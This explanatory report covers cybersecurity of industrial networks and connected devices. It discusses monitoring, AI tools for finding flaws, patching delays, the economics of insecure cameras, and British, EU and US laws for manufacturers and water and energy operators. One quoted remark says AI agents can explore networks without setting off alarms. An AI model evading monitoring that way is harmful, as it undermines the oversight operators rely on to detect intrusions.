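Industrial networks should be easier to monitor than office networks, because their machines repeat mostly the same messages all day. A model can learn a plant's routine and flag anything unusual, such as a change to a controller outside planned maintenance. But if a network carries a million messages a day and the model wrongly flags one in 10,000, it will produce 100 false alarms a day, and a utility with three employees would soon ignore them.

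SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* says Dragos estimates that fewer than 10 per cent of operational technology networks worldwide have any monitoring. Thirty per cent of the incidents Dragos handled in 2025 began with a hunch that something was wrong, and in most of those cases nobody had recorded the data that could have confirmed an attack.

The best available result comes from Rob Lee of Dragos, which sells network monitoring. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) reports that organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 across the industry. Companies that buy such monitoring may also have more staff and better backups, so monitoring probably accounts for only part of the difference. The figures also don't separate the effect of AI from that of ordinary monitoring.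 Monitoring may also miss attackers' AI. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that AI agents can already explore a network without necessarily setting off alarms.

### AI that finds flaws

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave access to Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, to organisations that secure the most critical software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most such work because it could also help attackers. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

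Anthropic announced two further forms of help that month. One gives defenders of power, water and transport systems AI models, on-site engineers and research on attackers. It is starting with a small group of security providers and is too new to judge. *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the company's caution that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

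The other is a free service that regularly scans open-source software, which anyone may reuse. Repairing that software can remove a shared flaw from many manufacturers' products at once, if the manufacturers pass the repair on. Open-source projects get reports of flaws sooner than before, but volunteers have to spend time checking the reports because they may contain errors.

Many specialists doubt that finding flaws faster helps much when repair is slow. Security Magazine describes organisations that still send crews by truck to patch 10,000 cameras. An AI model might find and exploit a flaw in hours, while the patching takes six months. At a steady pace, the average camera would stay vulnerable for three months after the patch came out. Attackers can also study a patch to learn which flaw it fixes, so releasing it may put cameras that are still unpatched at greater risk.

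An owner who knows about a flaw that has no patch may still be able to block the dangerous kind of message at a firewall, or replace the worst controllers first. But John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that some old systems are hard to replace and can't even be isolated without serious operational problems. He called the usual recommendations great advice that the industry needed 15 or 20 years ago. Owners of these old systems may have to add protection outside the computer, such as a valve that a worker can close by hand or a tank that holds another day's water.

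## Who is responsible for devices that endanger other people?

A water utility that adds a hand-operated valve or a bigger tank protects its own customers, but someone who buys a safer camera mostly protects strangers, so they have little reason to pay extra for it. Britain and the European Union now hold manufacturers responsible for basic security. The United States has a voluntary label that was still unfinished in April 2026, and it places few duties on its water utilities. Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these policies has reduced the number of insecure devices.

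### A two-dollar improvement that nobody buys

Suppose a company sells a million cameras at $20 each. For $2 more per camera, it could give each one its own password and supply security updates for five years. Without these protections, criminals hijack one camera in ten. Each hijacked camera takes part in traffic floods, and its share of the damage to other people is $40 over its life. It also slows its owner's connection, which costs the owner $3.

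An unimproved camera therefore costs strangers $4 on average and its owner 30 cents. If the improvement prevents all of this harm, spending $2 million on a million cameras avoids $4.3 million of harm. But the buyer would pay $2 to save 30 cents. The maker has no better reason to act, because if it charges $22 it loses sales to a rival charging $20, and if it charges $20 it earns $2 less on every camera. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the sale an externality.

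Buyers also can't see which camera is safer. A label would help them compare, but most would still be paying $2 to avoid an expected loss of 30 cents. Labels should work better for a business that would lose $30 if someone hijacked its camera, since its expected loss of $3 is more than the improvement costs. Lawsuits don't help much either, because the victim of a flood of traffic from 100,000 cameras would have to trace them all, and each did only $40 of damage.

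If the law requires the improvement, every maker has to spend the $2 and none can undercut the others by leaving it out. The same rule would waste money on a product if criminals hijacked only one device in fifty, because the expected harm would be only 86 cents per device. The case for a legal minimum therefore depends on how often criminals hijack devices and how much the hijackings cost other people, and estimates of both are poor.

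### Rules for manufacturers

| | Britain's product security law | EU Cyber Resilience Act | US Cyber Trust Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Makers, importers and sellers of consumer connected devices | Makers, importers and sellers of most connected hardware and software, including industrial controllers | Makers of consumer wireless devices that choose to join |
| Main requirements | No shared factory passwords, a contact for reporting flaws, and a stated period of security updates | Secure design and settings, security updates normally for at least five years, and reports of flaws that attackers are using | Tests that the government had not settled by April 2026 |
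| Maximum fine | £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | None for staying out |
| Start | 29 April 2024 | Reporting on 11 September 2026, most other duties on 11 December 2027 | Framework adopted in March 2024 |

None of the three requires anything of the household that owns the camera.

Britain's ban on shared passwords blocks the method Mirai first used to take over devices. It does not address software flaws, and makers may provide security updates for as short a time as they like, provided they tell buyers how long. Since 2022, separate British regulations have required new home car chargers to wait a random time, up to ten minutes by default, before they start or change their charging. Researchers have proposed similar delays for other high-power appliances.

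The European act covers products that connect directly or indirectly to another device or network (the law firm McCann FitzGerald, *Cyber Resilience Act*). When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must notify a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*). The first warning is due within 24 hours. Companies had previously shared such information mostly by choice (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026, *Get Ready*).

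Before the act passed, security specialists objected that collecting reports of unrepaired flaws in one place would attract spies. According to the European Commission, the final version lets a national team delay passing a report to other countries' teams in exceptional circumstances. The timetable has held so far. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, which Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre updated on 11 September 2026, confirms that reporting has begun and that the full product rules follow in December 2027. Those rules will generally not apply to devices already on the market by then, unless the maker substantially changes them.

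The American label has had a troubled start. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) created the programme in March 2024 and has conditionally approved 11 organisations to award the mark. It paused the programme in June 2025 because UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to lead it, had a joint venture with a Chinese firm and test sites in China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). UL withdrew that December. Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026) reports that Anne Neuberger, a cybersecurity adviser to President Biden, had defended the company, arguing that the government could have required it to test outside China.

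In April 2026 the FCC chose a non-profit, ioXt Alliance, as the new leader of its labelling programme. FCC staff were still reviewing UL's technical recommendations and had not put them out for public comment, according to the agency's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026). Even a finished label would not solve the buyer's 30-cent problem.

### Duties of operators

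A water utility differs from the camera's owner because its own customers suffer if the pumps stop. If it still spends too little on security, that is usually because it lacks money or expertise.

The EU's NIS2 directive applies to operators in energy, transport, water, health and other essential sectors, generally if they have at least 50 employees or a turnover above €10 million, so a utility with three employees is normally exempt. Covered operators must manage their cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. Fines for the most important operators can reach €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide revenue, and managers can be personally liable.

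Member states had to write NIS2 into national law by October 2024. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 countries that they had not fully done so. One was Poland, where attackers struck wind and solar farms seven months later. It's unclear whether the directive would have helped there, because a company that owns a single farm may be too small to come under it. In July 2026, *What solar asset owners need to know about cybersecurity and NIS2 compliance* (Norman, 2026) was still explaining what owners of solar plants had to do.

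The American government tried a similar approach for water in March 2023, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the agency was imposing a new rule without having the authority or following the required procedure. An appeals court put the requirement on hold in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. The court never decided whether the requirement was lawful, and it was not in force long enough for anyone to tell whether it worked.

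Two Democratic senators, Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar, returned to the idea after the 2026 attacks on water systems. Willson (2026), in *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*, reports that their Water Cyber Shield Act, introduced on 10 August, would give the EPA clear authority to make utilities repair weaknesses the agency identifies and would require large utilities to undergo cybersecurity evaluations. Schiff's office said he might try to add the bill to a larger package before the end of the year, but it appears to have gone no further by early December.

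### Money for small utilities

Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for water, told Willson that utilities needed more resources. Her committee had unanimously approved a water bill shortly before the attacks. The bill would let utilities use a $25 million annual resilience programme for cybersecurity as well as natural hazards, according to WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026). Shared equally, that is about $500 a year for each American community water system, and the same money would also have to cover protection against floods and wildfires.

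The House of Representatives passed its own water bill by 415 votes to 9 on 16 September (Duyshart, 2026, *U.S. House passes 2026 Water Resources Development Act*). The Senate's version was then waiting for a vote of the full chamber and appears not to have had one since.

Existing federal money often goes to bigger places. In late August the EPA (2026) announced $11.75 million for ten projects, all at systems that serve at least 10,000 people. Braham, with 1,700 people, could not have qualified. Only two of the ten project descriptions mention cyber threats. San Diego will receive $2.4 million to replace controllers and reduce its exposure to natural hazards. The agency also gives free advice to utilities of any size. In 2025 it found weaknesses at 277 water systems and worked with them on repairs.

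State governments and volunteers are filling some of the gap. New York announced the country's first state cybersecurity standards for water systems in March 2026 and awarded more than $9 million to 153 local projects in August, according to *New York awards $9M to protect water systems after cyberattacks* (Heyward, 2026). The awards average about $59,000, perhaps enough for a small utility to replace a few old machines. *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks* (Teale, 2026) describes funding proposals in other states and in Congress, and experts' warnings that systems remained vulnerable. In November, a new group began helping rural utilities in 26 states get free support, according to *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026).

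### Limits on remote control from abroad

A security standard offers little protection if the threat is the supplier or a government that can give it orders. Lithuania was early to legislate against this. In November 2024 its parliament voted 79 to 1 to bar suppliers from hostile countries, including China, from remotely controlling large solar, wind and battery installations. pv magazine's *Lithuania bans remote Chinese access to solar, wind, storage devices* (2024) reports that the ban covers installations above 100 kilowatts and applies from May 2025 to new ones and from May 2026 to existing ones. More than 1,000 solar and wind farms were above the threshold, according to LRT's *Lithuania passes law to block Chinese access to solar and wind farm* (2024).

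Under Lithuania's law, owners may still buy Chinese equipment. pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar* explains that the law only stops the manufacturer from updating, maintaining or adjusting it remotely without a third party. *Lithuania's grid operators can now disconnect solar plants without cybersecurity measures* (2026) reports that, since the second deadline, grid operators have been able to disconnect plants that don't comply. The main gap is household systems. Ten thousand of them, at 10 kilowatts each, could produce 100 megawatts, and the law would cover none of them.

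Poland has gone less far. In November 2026 its energy ministry recommended that grid operators write cybersecurity requirements into their agreements with renewable energy producers, according to *Poland pushes for cybersecurity requirements for renewables grid connections* (2026).

From November 2026, the European Commission bars EU funding for grid-connected projects that use solar or battery inverters from high-risk countries. Cormac Gilligan, an analyst quoted in S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026), expects this to affect about a fifth of projects and says European inverters might cost 10 to 20 per cent more. The inverter is a small part of a project's total cost. The head of the Czech solar association accepted the ban's purpose but objected to how quickly it is being introduced, because some countries have few European suppliers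 with local offices and service centres.

In March 2026 the United States barred new models of consumer routers made in any foreign country, according to the National Law Review. On 28 July it did the same for connected inverters. Models that already had approval may stay on sale, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) notes. Steptoe's *FCC substantially revises Covered List restrictions on foreign-produced power inverters* (2026) reports that in August the government limited the ban to inverters meant to work alongside the public grid. It also extended the ban to inverters that have a place for a communication module, so a maker can't avoid the ban by selling the module separately.

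These bans fit the danger less closely than Lithuania's law does. Stoel Rives' *It Happened* (2026) concludes that exemptions from the inverter ban depend on a commitment to manufacture in the United States, not on security. The listing also restricted updates to inverters already in use. This could have left known flaws unrepaired, so the government waived the restriction for software updates the same day. Domestic inverters can also contain a shared flaw, as some European ones have. Lithuania's rule offers some protection against a hostile supplier and against an intruder on the supplier's platform, if the third party checks what it passes on.

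### The case against mandates

A $50,000 upgrade costs $50 a person in a town of 1,000 and five cents a person in a city of a million. Lawmakers have therefore been reluctant to impose rules on the smallest utilities. But exempting them leaves their towns as exposed as before, and many of the systems attacked in July were small or medium-sized. A government could instead apply the rules to every utility and pay the small ones' costs. Some of the most useful steps, such as changing a factory password, cost very little.

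Rules also take years to write. The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, and its main duties will begin more than eleven years after Mirai appeared. John Gallagher, a vice president of the security company Viakoo, told Sabin that attackers will always be faster than "bureaucratic budget cycles and multiyear legislative processes". This is a good reason not to write particular technologies into law, but a weaker objection to rules about passwords and exposed controllers, because the advice on those has hardly changed. Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, told Willson that the protections missing in the water attacks were basic and that specialists had known about them "for, honestly, decades".

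The most serious objection may be that organisations learn to produce documents instead of improving security. Under a 2018 American law, water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including cyber risks, and certify to the EPA that they have done so, but they do not have to submit the assessment. In May 2024 the EPA said that more than 70 per cent of the systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic requirements of the law, and that some still used factory passwords. The European act has a similar weakness, since manufacturers will assess most products themselves. Inspectors can avoid part of the problem by testing equipment directly, for example by scanning for controllers exposed to the internet.

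### Have the laws made devices safer?

Of the device laws compared here, only Britain's has been fully in force long enough to test, and even there a large effect would be surprising so soon. If connected devices last eight years and owners replace them at a steady rate, only about a third of those in British homes would be new enough to be covered by December 2026, even if every seller obeyed the law. Worldwide botnet counts can't isolate the law's effect, partly because some recent botnets did not depend on weak passwords.

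A convincing test of the law would compare infection rates among similar devices sold before and after it took effect, both in Britain and in a country without such a law. Fines and declarations of compliance would measure only what regulators and lawyers had done.

There is better evidence for having internet providers restrict the connections of customers with infected devices, which none of these device laws requires. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, worked with a Dutch provider whose customers had devices infected with Mirai. When the provider restricted their connections and told them how to fix the problem, 92 per cent of the infections were gone within 14 days. Sending only an email had no measurable effect compared with sending nothing. The provider can see the infection and reach the owner, but it has to pay for the work and may annoy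 a customer to protect other people's websites.
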